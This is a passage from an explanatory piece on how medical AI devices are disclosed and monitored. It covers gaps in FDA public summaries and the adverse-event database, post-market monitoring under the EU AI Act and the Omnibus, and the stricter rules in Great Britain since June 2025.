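Before buying a model, a hospital can read the public summary of the evidence that the FDA reviewed. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues examined the records of 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6 per cent reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, 18.4 per cent reported their ages, and 46.1 per cent gave detailed results of performance studies. Companies may have given the FDA more information than it published, so its reviews were not necessarily as incomplete as the records. But a hospital with only the summary often could not tell whether a model had been tested on patients like its own.

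For software to stay exempt from device regulation, the FDA expects its developer to describe the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether it represents their patients. Yet the public summary of a device the FDA has reviewed may lack this information, although the device's labelling can contain more. Clairity Breast's summary shows that much fuller disclosure is possible, as it gives results by subgroup and scanner.

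Public records also provide weak evidence of how medical models perform after sale. Boris Babic and colleagues studied the FDA's database of adverse events for about 950 AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the system was insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. The database is better suited to recording events such as a broken pump than a gradual loss of accuracy. If the heart-failure model gives a low risk to someone who later becomes ill, the case might go unreported, because some people with a correctly estimated low risk do become ill.

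In the EU, the AI Act will require companies to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Omnibus replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission will publish by 2 September 2027. Companies can adapt monitoring to their products, but hospitals may find it harder to compare the results.

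The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, its medicines and devices regulator treats models like this one as medical devices, and their makers have had to meet stricter monitoring rules since June 2025. They must look for problems in use as well as respond to complaints, which is particularly important when clinicians may never notice a model's mistakes.
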